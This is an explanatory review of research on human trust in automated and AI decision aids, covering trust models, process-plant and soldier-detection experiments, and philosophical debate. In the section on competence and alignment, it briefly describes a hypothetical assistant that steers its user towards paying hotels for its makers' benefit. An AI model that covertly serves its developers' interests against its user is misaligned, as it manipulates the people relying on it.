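# Trust in AI decision support: reliability, explanations and system values

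## What it means to trust an automated system

Researchers who study trust in automation examine how people decide how much to rely on machines that advise them or act on their behalf. Much of the early work dealt with autopilots and industrial plant controllers. The subjects now include programs that read medical scans, self-driving cars and general-purpose chatbots.

When an AI program marks a faint shadow on a chest scan as a probable tumour, and the doctor would otherwise have passed over it, the decision to order a biopsy depends on several questions that are easy to confuse. Is the program usually right about scans of this kind? Can the doctor find out why it marked this shadow? Was it designed to benefit the patient, or tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits? A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A program with an excellent record may give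 no reasons, and one that gives persuasive reasons may be wrong a third of the time. An accurate program that gives clear reasons may still be designed to benefit someone other than the patient.

The doctor may call the program a gimmick in front of a colleague and still order the biopsy it recommends, so what she says about the program is a poor guide to whether she follows it. Neither what she says nor what she does shows whether the program deserves her trust.

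### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and research on machines, gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in this field. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

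People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

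Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who had not considered how rare the danger was. Suppose one check in every thousand involves a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. There will be about ten false alarms for every real one, so it is understandable if an operator learns to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the operator's performance, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

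Where a machine gives advice, overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right.

Lee and See partly blame the misuse and disuse of automation on poor calibration, meaning a mismatch between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, may lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, may lead to disuse. They say trust has low resolution when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to it, as when a doctor rates her trust in a poor program at six out of ten and in a superb one at seven. They use "specificity" for whether trust changes with the particular function and moment. If a program reads adults' lungs well and children's badly, no single level of trust in it will suit both.

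Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a program is right about nine scans in ten and a doctor believes it is right that often, her trust is calibrated. But if she follows every diagnosis, she will still act on a wrong one about one time in ten, because she can't tell from the average which diagnoses are wrong. To do better, she needs some sign of whether each diagnosis is right, and this is a large part of what people hope to get from explanations.

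A person can also judge the system correctly but misjudge how well they would do without it. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, imagine a commuter on her usual motorway with time to spare, whose outdated navigation device suggests a detour through local roads. She may judge the device accurately and still follow it because she underrates her chances of arriving on time without it. They therefore judge a decision to trust by comparing the person's actual chances of success with and without the system. By that standard, an appropriate decision can still turn out badly, whereas the stricter, case-by-case standard counts following any wrong answer as a failure. Experiments on advice mostly need the stricter standard because it yields a score.

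### Grounds for trusting a person, and a machine

The most influential account of why one person trusts another comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions matter to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile this definition with Lee and See's by putting the two in sequence. In their account, a person forms an attitude towards the system, weighs it against the perceived risk, and becomes willing or unwilling to depend on the system.

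Mayer and his co-authors found three grounds for such willingness: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but keep her away from an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a manager committed to profit at any cost lacks it unless the truster shares that principle. All three matter to a young employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with ability and integrity but no attachment to the employee might use a confession of mistakes in whatever way best suited the company. A kind mentor without ability might accidentally damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people.

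Mayer and colleagues insist that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes employees who bring bad news, they can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any.

Lee and See applied this to machines, using three terms from earlier work by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it. Lee and See pair performance with ability, process with integrity and purpose with benevolence, and the doctor's three questions about the scan fit the same categories. People also use one to judge another, guessing the method from the results or the results from the designers' aims. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of the three can be volatile, and that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile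 than trust based on reliable performance alone. The evidence they cite for the second claim comes from close relationships between people, so experiments would have to test whether it holds for machines.

Lee and See's categories don't match those of Mayer and colleagues exactly. Lee and See place reliability under performance, next to ability, whereas Mayer and colleagues, sorting the same earlier list of trust factors, treat unreliability as evidence against integrity. That makes sense for a colleague who repeatedly fails to turn up, but not for a program that misreads one scan in five, because the program has not broken a promise. Mayer and colleagues also treat agreement in values as close to integrity, while Lee and See list it under purpose, with benevolence. If an experimenter gave a machine the user's values and trust rose, the two teams would therefore disagree about which ground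 for trust she had changed.

Lee and See's paraphrase also changes the meaning of benevolence. In the original model, a benevolent mentor wants to do the employee good. Lee and See describe benevolence as the extent to which the two parties' motives align, but a mentor may wish an employee well while disagreeing with everything the employee wants. They define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. A slot machine can meet that definition while working against its user's interests.

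Lee and See acknowledge that the largest difficulty is automation's lack of intentions. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, and a program that reads scans has neither. Lee and See offer two replies. The first is that designers make a machine for some purpose, so it carries their intentions. The second is that people readily attribute motives to machines, especially as machines take on human features such as speech. A user can be right or wrong about what the designers intended. Her habit of attributing motives may explain why she trusts a machine, but it gives her no reason to.

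### Two meanings of "system values"

Researchers who write about a system's values may mean whose interests it serves. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who thinks of an AI assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit him, when its makers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Researchers may instead mean how far the system's priorities resemble the user's, as when a traveller who puts price above comfort gets an assistant that ranks hotels the same way. One theory holds that this resemblance creates trust by itself.

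A system can serve a user's interests without resembling the user, and the reverse is also true. A program that presses a smoker to quit serves his health but shares few of his priorities, while a chatbot that endorses its user's every opinion resembles him closely and may do him no good. A system can also serve its user in ways that harm other people, and people seem to mind this less than they might. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), cites studies in which people trusted self-driving cars that protect passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, and were slower to call an AI's unfair decision unjust when they gained by it. If these findings are typical, a system can earn users' trust by taking their side, even if it is not morally good.

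*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, separates the values that designers intend for a system, the values they succeed in building into it, and the values that show in its results. The makers of the scan program may intend equal care for every patient, but patients at the clinic may not get it, and a user who has read only the brochure knows only what the makers intended.

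### Trust, or only reliance

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different writers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients rely on a physician's training, but they also have a moral expectation that she will act in their interest. A patient whose physician neglects him may feel betrayed and demand an explanation or an apology, whereas a driver whose car fails to start is disappointed but doesn't expect the car to apologise. On this view, a doctor who says she trusts her scan program is using the word loosely. Critics add that such talk can do harm because it shifts responsibility from the developers to the machine.

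Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives a recent version of the argument for AI systems that generate text and answer questions. He grants that such a system may be accurate with high probability, but argues that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what she tells you. He borrows the example of a science teacher who is privately a creationist but teaches evolution accurately and well because her job requires it. Her pupils learn nothing false from her, but would still feel betrayed if they found out. Pritchard thinks a generative system cannot meet even the minimum condition of belief, because it mimics thought without understanding its own sentences, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve them. His argument depends on the premise that these systems lack understanding, which he presents as the general consensus while noting that some researchers dissent.

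He then denies that generative AI earns even the trust people place in objects. Such trust requires safety, by which he means that the desired outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time, but nearly jams on every jump because of a design flaw, is reliable in terms of probability, yet no skydiver should trust it. The example is persuasive, though some of its force may come from the number, since one failure in a hundred is dreadful for a parachute whatever the cause. When the stakes are lower, a person might reasonably accept a known rate of failure without asking how close each success came to failing.

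The philosophers Baron and Fan disagree about whether a good enough track record can make it appropriate to trust an AI system that nobody can explain. Baron holds that it can, while Fan holds that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, judges Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. In the doctor's case, the dispute is over whether a good answer to her question about accuracy can make up for having no answer to her question about reasons.

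Some of those who think that people can trust machines use a weaker definition of trust. On one account in Durán and Pozzi's survey, to trust a system is to rely on it without monitoring it, which doesn't require the machine to have mental states. Others say that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who designed and tested it. Manzini and colleagues argue that dealing with modern AI systems involves the uncertainty that marks trust, because the systems are opaque and sometimes depart from what their own developers intended. Mere reliance, as philosophers describe it, suits things that behave regularly. But uncertainty doesn't seem to be enough to turn reliance into trust. The weather is also uncertain, and a farmer who depends on it does not thereby trust it in any sense that a philosopher would recognise.

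Everett and colleagues distinguish whether machines are fit objects of trust from whether people treat them as such. People evidently do. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This is enough for most experiments, because Lee and See define trust by whether the user expects help, regardless of the machine's motives. Whether machines are fit objects of trust still matters when researchers interpret their results. If Pritchard is right, a person who rates a chatbot as sincere is making a mistake, and the rating measures the extent of that mistake.

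### Competence and alignment

Manzini and her co-authors ask when a user's trust in an AI assistant is justified, rather than describing users' attitudes. They argue that the assistant must be both competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. The company behind it must also have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to build it for the user's benefit.

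Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant that plans and carries out a long series of steps on someone's behalf has many chances to depart from what that person wanted. The company that built it has its own aims, including profit, and knows far more than the user about what the assistant optimises for. In one of their examples, developers train a medical assistant on an internet forum where laypeople discuss their ailments, and it gives compelling but unsafe advice, which the developers never wanted. In another, a holiday assistant steers its user towards paying hotels, as its developers intended. Better engineering would help with the medical assistant, but it might only make the holiday assistant's steering more effective. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about how the company conducts itself and what outside bodies can check, as well as evidence from the assistant's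 design.

The account clearly separates trust that fits the user's evidence from trust that the system deserves, since a user can have good grounds for trust and still be unlucky. Its use of "alignment" is less careful, because the word covers both integrity and benevolence, and both the user's values and the user's interests. The smoker's case shows that values and interests can conflict, and the account does not settle which should take priority. The account also refers to users, but in the clinic the user is the doctor, while the person who could be harmed is the patient. A program that got the doctor through the morning's scans by noon could suit her priorities perfectly, and so count as aligned with its user, but still fail the patient.

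### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and by observing their behaviour. Questionnaires range from a single question, such as whether the respondent trusts ChatGPT, to scales of many items, which often mix the attitude of trust with opinions about the system's reliability. Behavioural measures record whether people follow advice, hand over a task, or revise their own answer after seeing the machine's. Some experimenters adapt the trust game from economics, in which one player sends money to another, who may return some of it or keep it all. The game is awkward to adapt because an AI in the second player's role has no evident use for money. Questionnaires and behavioural measures can give conflicting results. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, and a cross-cultural study in which people reported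 less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Behaviour also depends on factors other than trust, since a heavy workload can keep people from using a system they intend to use. Neither method shows whether the trust was deserved. Judging that requires knowing when the system was right, which an experimenter can arrange in advance but a doctor reading a scan usually cannot.

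## Trust and faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In the 1980s, Muir and Moray studied trust using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and Lee and Moray followed with an orange juice version. The researchers could choose when to introduce a fault, ask operators how much they trusted the equipment, and see whether they switched it to manual control.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the milk plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flowed from a main vat to a heater, and a valve then directed it according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat as pasteurised. Hotter milk had burnt and went to waste, while cooler milk returned to the main vat. The operator managed the pump and the heating to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. The operator could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

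Muir and Moray varied the quality of the pump's control and display. Some errors were constant, so operators could learn to expect them, and others varied unpredictably. After each session, the operators answered a questionnaire about their trust. The researchers measured reliance by the proportion of time the pump spent in automatic mode and the number of manual adjustments.

Lee and Moray's plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could run by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the procedure. Each operator completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. A faulty pump's output differed from the rate the operator had set by an average of 15 to 35 per cent, so a pump set to 100 litres might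 deliver around 65 or 135.

### Faults, distrust and manual control

Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This reaction may be reasonable, because a harmless fault is still evidence that the pump can go wrong, and the next fault may spoil the milk.

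Operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted its other function less, but they continued to trust separate components and other systems. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was specific to the component but not to the function.

Operators used the automation they trusted and took manual control where they did not, and trust and use were highly correlated. They also checked trusted automation less often. Both habits make it harder to correct a mistaken level of trust. Operators who rarely check the pump may miss a fault that should lower their trust, and switching to manual control gives them no further evidence of how well the automatic controller would perform.

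Muir had adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that people expect both competence and responsibility from those they trust, where responsibility means a duty to put the other person's interests first. She and Moray predicted that competence would matter more in the plant, and it did. But the experiment barely tested responsibility, because the plant's purpose was never in doubt. The pump was there to help the operator pasteurise milk, and every fault was a failure at that task. No controller was secretly tuned to save electricity at the cost of the operator's score, for example. The faults Lee and Moray used were of the same kind. These experiments can show how people respond to good and bad performance, but they cannot show that performance matters more than purpose, since purpose did not vary.

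Muir also expected operators to base their trust first on the plant's predictability, meaning how consistently it behaved, then on its dependability as a whole, and finally on faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet seen. Psychologists had proposed this order for close relationships between people. In the plant, the order was reversed. Faith best predicted overall trust at the beginning, then dependability did, and later predictability. This makes some sense, because a newcomer has no record to judge by.

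Jieun Lee did not reproduce the reversed order when she repeated the experiment with twelve male students, a larger sample than the original, and later with engineering students of both sexes. In both cases dependability was the best predictor of trust at most stages, including the start. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the version she and her co-workers published in 2021 as a failed replication. Her operators also used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's had, which she attributes to three decades of growing familiarity with technology. With so few operators, and ratings of predictability, dependability and faith that probably rise and fall together, small differences could determine which one best predicted trust, so it would be unwise to rely on either order.

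### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray wanted to know how quickly trust falls after a fault and how quickly it returns. They first related each rating to the plant's current output and any current fault, which left out everything that had happened earlier. They then turned to time-series analysis, a family of methods for predicting a quantity from its own past and from other quantities that change alongside it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation with its fitted numbers. Multiplied out, it reads:

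T(t) = 0.570 T(t − 1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t − 1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t − 1)

T(t) is the operator's trust on trial t, and T(t − 1) is trust on the previous trial. P is performance, the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for an average error of 15 per cent to 4 for an error of 35 per cent. The general form also includes a random term for influences outside the operator's control (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*).

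Trust changes gradually because the first term carries over 57 per cent of its previous level. Better output raises trust a little, by 0.62 points for every ten percentage points. A fault lowers trust directly, in addition to any effect of lost output, which fits Muir and Moray's finding about harmless faults. The previous trial's fault has a positive sign because the previous trust rating, already lowered by that fault, carries over into the present one. Without this correction, the equation would make trust recover too slowly.

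Suppose an operator's trust has settled at 8 when the largest fault occurs for a single trial and output drops by 20 percentage points. The fault lowers trust by 2.96 points and the lost output lowers it by another 1.24, leaving it at 3.8. If everything then returns to normal, trust recovers most of the loss on the next trial, reaching about 7.1, and then rises more slowly to 7.5 and 7.7 over the following two trials.

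If output returned to normal but the fault remained, the equation predicts that trust would fall to just under 4 and stay there. Jieun Lee reports that trust in Lee and Moray's plant began to recover even while a fault continued. According to the equation, this could happen only if output rose, as it would if operators learnt to work around the faulty pump. Their trust would then be recovering because the plant as a whole was doing better, although the pump had not improved.

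Lee and Moray included only one earlier trial because adding more did not improve the fit. Older events still have some effect through the trust that carries over, but the effect shrinks by 43 per cent with every trial. In this model, the pump's performance two days earlier has almost no effect on an operator's current trust.

The equation describes the data without explaining why trust should be a sum of these particular terms. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it may apply only to experiments like the one that produced it, because anyone using it needs measures of performance and fault size. The equation can also give impossible values. In the example, an operator whose trust started at 4 would have ended up below zero, on a scale that starts at 1.

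Raeth and Reising tried to adapt Lee and Moray's model for fighter pilots, but had difficulty because its basis was narrow. Lee and Moray had tested no fault larger than 35 per cent, so Raeth and Reising had to guess how trust would respond to total failure. They also had to add a term for danger, which a simulated juice plant does not have. Victor Riley pointed out to them that events in the plant happened much more slowly than in a cockpit. Applying the results to ordinary consumers may raise similar problems. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn of limits in applying earlier findings on automation to consumer products.

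### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automatic pump may still leave it on if she thinks she would do worse by hand. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments in the plant. In the second, he studied operators' confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automatic controllers. The main result, which he and Moray published in 1994, was that operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher.

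Two operators might both rate their trust in a pump at 6 but differ in how confident they are in controlling it by hand. One rates her confidence at 4 and leaves the pump on automatic, while the other rates his at 8 and runs it manually. A researcher who had asked only about trust would struggle to explain why they acted differently.

A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. That is a good fit, but it applies to use of the controllers, not to how well the earlier equation predicted trust. The individual biases also contributed to the fit. They represent an operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, regardless of her current view of the pump. In Lee's third experiment, the result held with different faults, and the biases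 matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

If people decide whether to use a machine by comparing it with themselves, a person can judge the machine accurately and still misuse it, as Wisniewski and colleagues' commuter did by underrating her own chances. An operator who overrates her own skill can just as easily make the opposite mistake and reject a controller she correctly believes to be good. Improving the controller might not change her mind.

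The comparison may also work differently when people switch automation off than when they switch it back on. Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that people who can do a task themselves and use automation mainly to save effort will switch it off quickly after a failure but be slow to switch it back on after it recovers.

Trust guides how operators share work with people as well as with machines. *The dynamics of trust* describes two later process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. In the first, trust was related to task allocation in the same way for both, but more weakly for human partners. Low trust apparently did less to make operators take work back from a person than from automation.

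### Counting successes and failures

Later researchers proposed a simpler account of how trust changes with experience. Yang and colleagues list the patterns that such an account should reproduce. Trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous one. Failures lower trust more than successes raise it. With repeated use of the same system, an average person's trust in it eventually stabilises.

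They describe a model in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two counts determine its shape. Each success adds to one count and each failure to the other, and the average level of trust is the success count divided by the total. Both counts can start above zero to represent what a person expected before she used the system. Unlike Lee and Moray's equation, the model cannot produce a level of trust outside the scale.

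Suppose a user's counts are 8 successes and 2 failures, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. If failures and successes count equally, one more failure lowers it to 0.73. If a failure counts five times as much as a success, the failure count rises to 7 and trust falls to 8/15, or 0.53. It then takes 20 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.80 (28/35). At these weights, a system has to be right about 95 per cent of the time to keep her trust at 0.80, so a person who weighs failures this heavily will trust most systems less than their records justify.

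The model also accounts for why trust settles. A user with a longer history, and counts of 80 and 20, also has trust of 0.80, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.76. Early failures therefore lower trust far more than late ones. It is hard to tell from laboratory work how long people's trust stays settled. Renata and Lee note in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of how trust converges typically last only hours or days.

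Yang and colleagues found that an aid's failures changed people's trust in it more than its successes did. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Each person made a choice, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, and then rated their trust. A failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and a success raised it more when their first choice had been wrong. People were apparently judging the aid partly by what it did for them, so a record of right and wrong recommendations doesn't fully explain their trust.

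A pure count also leaves out the order of events, so a failure yesterday matters as much as a failure a moment ago. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation*, tested this assumption with data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learnt whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability usually changed during the task without warning.

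Strickland and colleagues compared a version of the Beta model that weighted successes and failures equally with six other models of learning and a baseline with no learning. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one model, the Beta model was the best for at most 9 per cent in any condition. A simple count of outcomes did not describe the students well because they gave extra weight to the latest one.

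The account that did best overall assumes that each person keeps two running estimates of the aid's reliability. After every outcome, each estimate moves some fraction of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. One estimate moves slowly and the other quickly. The person normally goes by the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart to suggest that the aid's reliability has changed.

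On average in one group, the slow estimate moved 3 per cent of the way towards each new outcome, and the fast one moved 35 per cent. The person's judgement switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the two differed by 0.31. With these values, if both estimates start at 0.80, one failure leaves the judgement at about 0.78. An immediate second failure drops it to 0.34, and one success then brings it back to 0.76. But people differed a good deal. In one condition, where the aid's reliability dipped only slightly and briefly, a model with no learning best fitted nearly half of the people with clear results.

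Lee and Moray's equation resembles the fast estimate because old trials soon stop mattering, while the Beta model, which never discounts old trials, resembles a very slow one. People seem to use both kinds of estimate. But Strickland and colleagues measured beliefs about reliability, which they note are only part of what shapes trust.

### When reliability rises or falls

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) found that trust in an automated aid declined both when its reliability fell and when it rose. If experience drives trust, then trust should have grown as the aid improved. Over 300 trials, participants judged which colour was dominant in an image, with a recommendation from the aid. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another.

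In a second experiment the aid started at 70 per cent and rose to 100, and this time trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after using an unreliable system, and that they should not start using a system until it is good enough.

The Beta model can explain only part of this. If people expect the aid to be good, their trust will drop when it is right only half the time. But as the aid improves and successes accumulate, the success share should begin to rise, even if each failure counts five times as much as a success.

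There may be a simpler reason why people failed to notice the improvement. Participants weren't told whether their answers were correct, so they could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with their own impressions. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time unaided, on a question with two possible answers. She will agree half the time with an aid that guesses at random, and 70 per cent of the time with a perfect one, so the aid will seem to her to have gone only from poor to mediocre. For someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, agreement would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. This would fit Rittenberg and colleagues' finding that reliability influenced trust more when self-confidence increased, provided that the more confident people were also better at the task. The skill behind self-confidence would then help people judge the aid, even though self-confidence also competes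 with trust.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a similar task to look at behaviour directly. Participants decided whether an image had more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose for one group and fell for the other, in steps of ten percentage points with 50 trials at each step. Among the 80 participants included in the analysis, trust did not change significantly in either group. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they became more inclined to switch to its answer if it was improving and less inclined if it was deteriorating.

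Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that dependence on a system can change independently of trust. The effect was modest, since only the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant, not either trend by itself. People may also have been responding to the images rather than to the aid. Those who disagree with a good aid are usually wrong and may already be unsure of what they saw, so they have less reason to keep their answer than those who disagree with a bad aid, who are more often right. People could therefore switch to a better aid's answer more often without having learnt anything about its reliability. The accuracy of their final answers also followed the aid's reliability, but that would happen even if they switched equally often throughout, because a better aid's answer is more likely to be correct.

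Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 participants the true answer after every trial, which should have helped them judge the aid. The aid's reliability again either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Trust still stayed level in both groups as reliability changed, and it was higher throughout in the group that began with a reliable aid.

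This result is harder to explain with a model that only counts successes and failures. By the end, both groups had seen the same 225 successes and 75 failures in a different order, so such a model predicts equal final trust, whatever weight it gives each failure. Models that favour recent events do even worse, because they predict that the group with the improving aid would finish with more trust. A lasting first impression fits better. However, the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test that Holland and Neyedli report appears to treat several measurements from each participant as if they came from different people. This makes a chance difference more likely to look real.

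The students who classified ships also had feedback after every decision, and their estimates did move towards the aid's true reliability, although they lagged behind it. However, they were estimating the chance that the aid's next classification would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli's participants said how far they agreed that they could trust the system. Lee and See would call the estimate a belief and the agreement an attitude, and a person may well notice that an aid has improved without feeling more trust in it. Neither group learned why the aid had gone wrong.

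## A soldier-detection aid whose mistakes were explained

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) told some participants why an automated aid might make mistakes. In three experiments, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at pictures of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army post, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. The aid also indicated whether it had detected a soldier in each picture.

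At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Those who learnt why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

### Following the aid and betting on it

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments with the same task. Students saw about 200 slides, each for three-quarters of a second, and about half showed a soldier. The researchers told the students that the aid was a program that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The aid displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

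In one experiment, the students saw the aid's verdict before giving their own. The aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and the researchers told the students this early on. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and her colleagues concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it, however reliable it was.

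That conclusion is about rates, and the totals can look different. The totals here are rough because they treat the rates as simple shares of wrong answers, whereas the researchers calculated them with signal detection theory. Over 200 slides, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time gives wrong advice on 20, and a student would follow that advice on about 5. It gives right advice on 180, and she would reject it on about 23. With an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time, she would make about 22 errors by following it and 16 by rejecting it. The balance changes because a more accurate aid gives people fewer chances to rely on it too much and more chances to rely on it too little.

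In other experiments the students gave their answer before seeing the aid's. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count. Of those who had just learnt that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment explained their choice by saying that they trusted themselves more than the aid.

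Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for looking carefully. People can rely on the aid's verdict this way only if they see it before making their own judgement. But the experiments also measured different things. A student who sees the verdict first can follow it on the slides where she saw nothing clearly and overrule it on the rest. A student who bets on the aid gives up her own judgement on all ten slides, even those where she would have been sure. Some people might well follow the aid on unclear slides but refuse to bet on it, while trusting it equally in both cases.

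### A reason that fits good and bad aids alike

An unexplained mistake may suggest that a machine is broken. If people know the cause, the same mistake looks like a limit of the machine's skill, and certainly not like a deliberate choice against the user. Lee and See would say that knowing the cause gives people some grounds to trust the aid's process. The trust equation from the juice plant has no term for whether people know the cause, so all faults of the same size count equally.

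People can know why a program makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. A program that looks for human-like contrasts might mistake a shadow for a soldier, whether it is right nine times in ten or six times in ten. Suppose that, after seeing some errors, people believe the better program is right 70 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent. If hearing about the shadows raises both estimates by 15 points, the estimate for the better program rises to 85 per cent, closer to the true 90, but the estimate for the worse one rises from the correct 60 per cent to 75, which is much too high. The explanation would reduce disuse of the better program and encourage misuse of the worse one.

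An explanation of the aid's mistakes could do more good if it helped people tell which verdicts to doubt. Someone who knows that the program mistakes shadows for soldiers could discount "present" on a slide full of shadows and accept it on a bare hillside. This is hard when the slide disappears in under a second. The explanation also concerned the aid in general, whereas some AI systems explain individual outputs.

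*The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments in which trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and then recovered. Information given beforehand prevented the fall. The drivers' steady trust may have been well calibrated, because people who already know about a limitation learn little from seeing it happen. It may equally be that, as with the soldier-detection aid, the information made them excuse a fault that ought to have worried them. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the same warning about a reliable car and an unreliable one.

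### False alarms and misses

The soldier-detecting aid could report a soldier who wasn't there (a false alarm) or overlook one who was (a miss). The researchers told the students to treat both errors as equally serious, but the two call for different responses from the user.

Two aids can have the same overall reliability but differ in which of their answers a user can trust. Suppose 100 slides contain a soldier and 100 do not. An aid that never misses a soldier but raises a false alarm on 30 empty slides is right 85 per cent of the time. Its "absent" reports are always correct, but 30 of its 130 "present" reports are wrong. An aid that raises no false alarms but misses 30 soldiers is also right 85 per cent of the time, but its user can always believe "present" and should be wary of "absent".

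Researchers who study alarms measure separately whether people respond when an alarm sounds, which they call compliance, and whether people carry on with other work when it is silent. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance on silence, more or less independently. But in a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms weakened both, while misses weakened only reliance on silence. The researchers suggested that false alarms had lowered trust in the system as a whole. If so, people were generalising too far, because a detector that often gives false alarms may still be dependable when it is silent.

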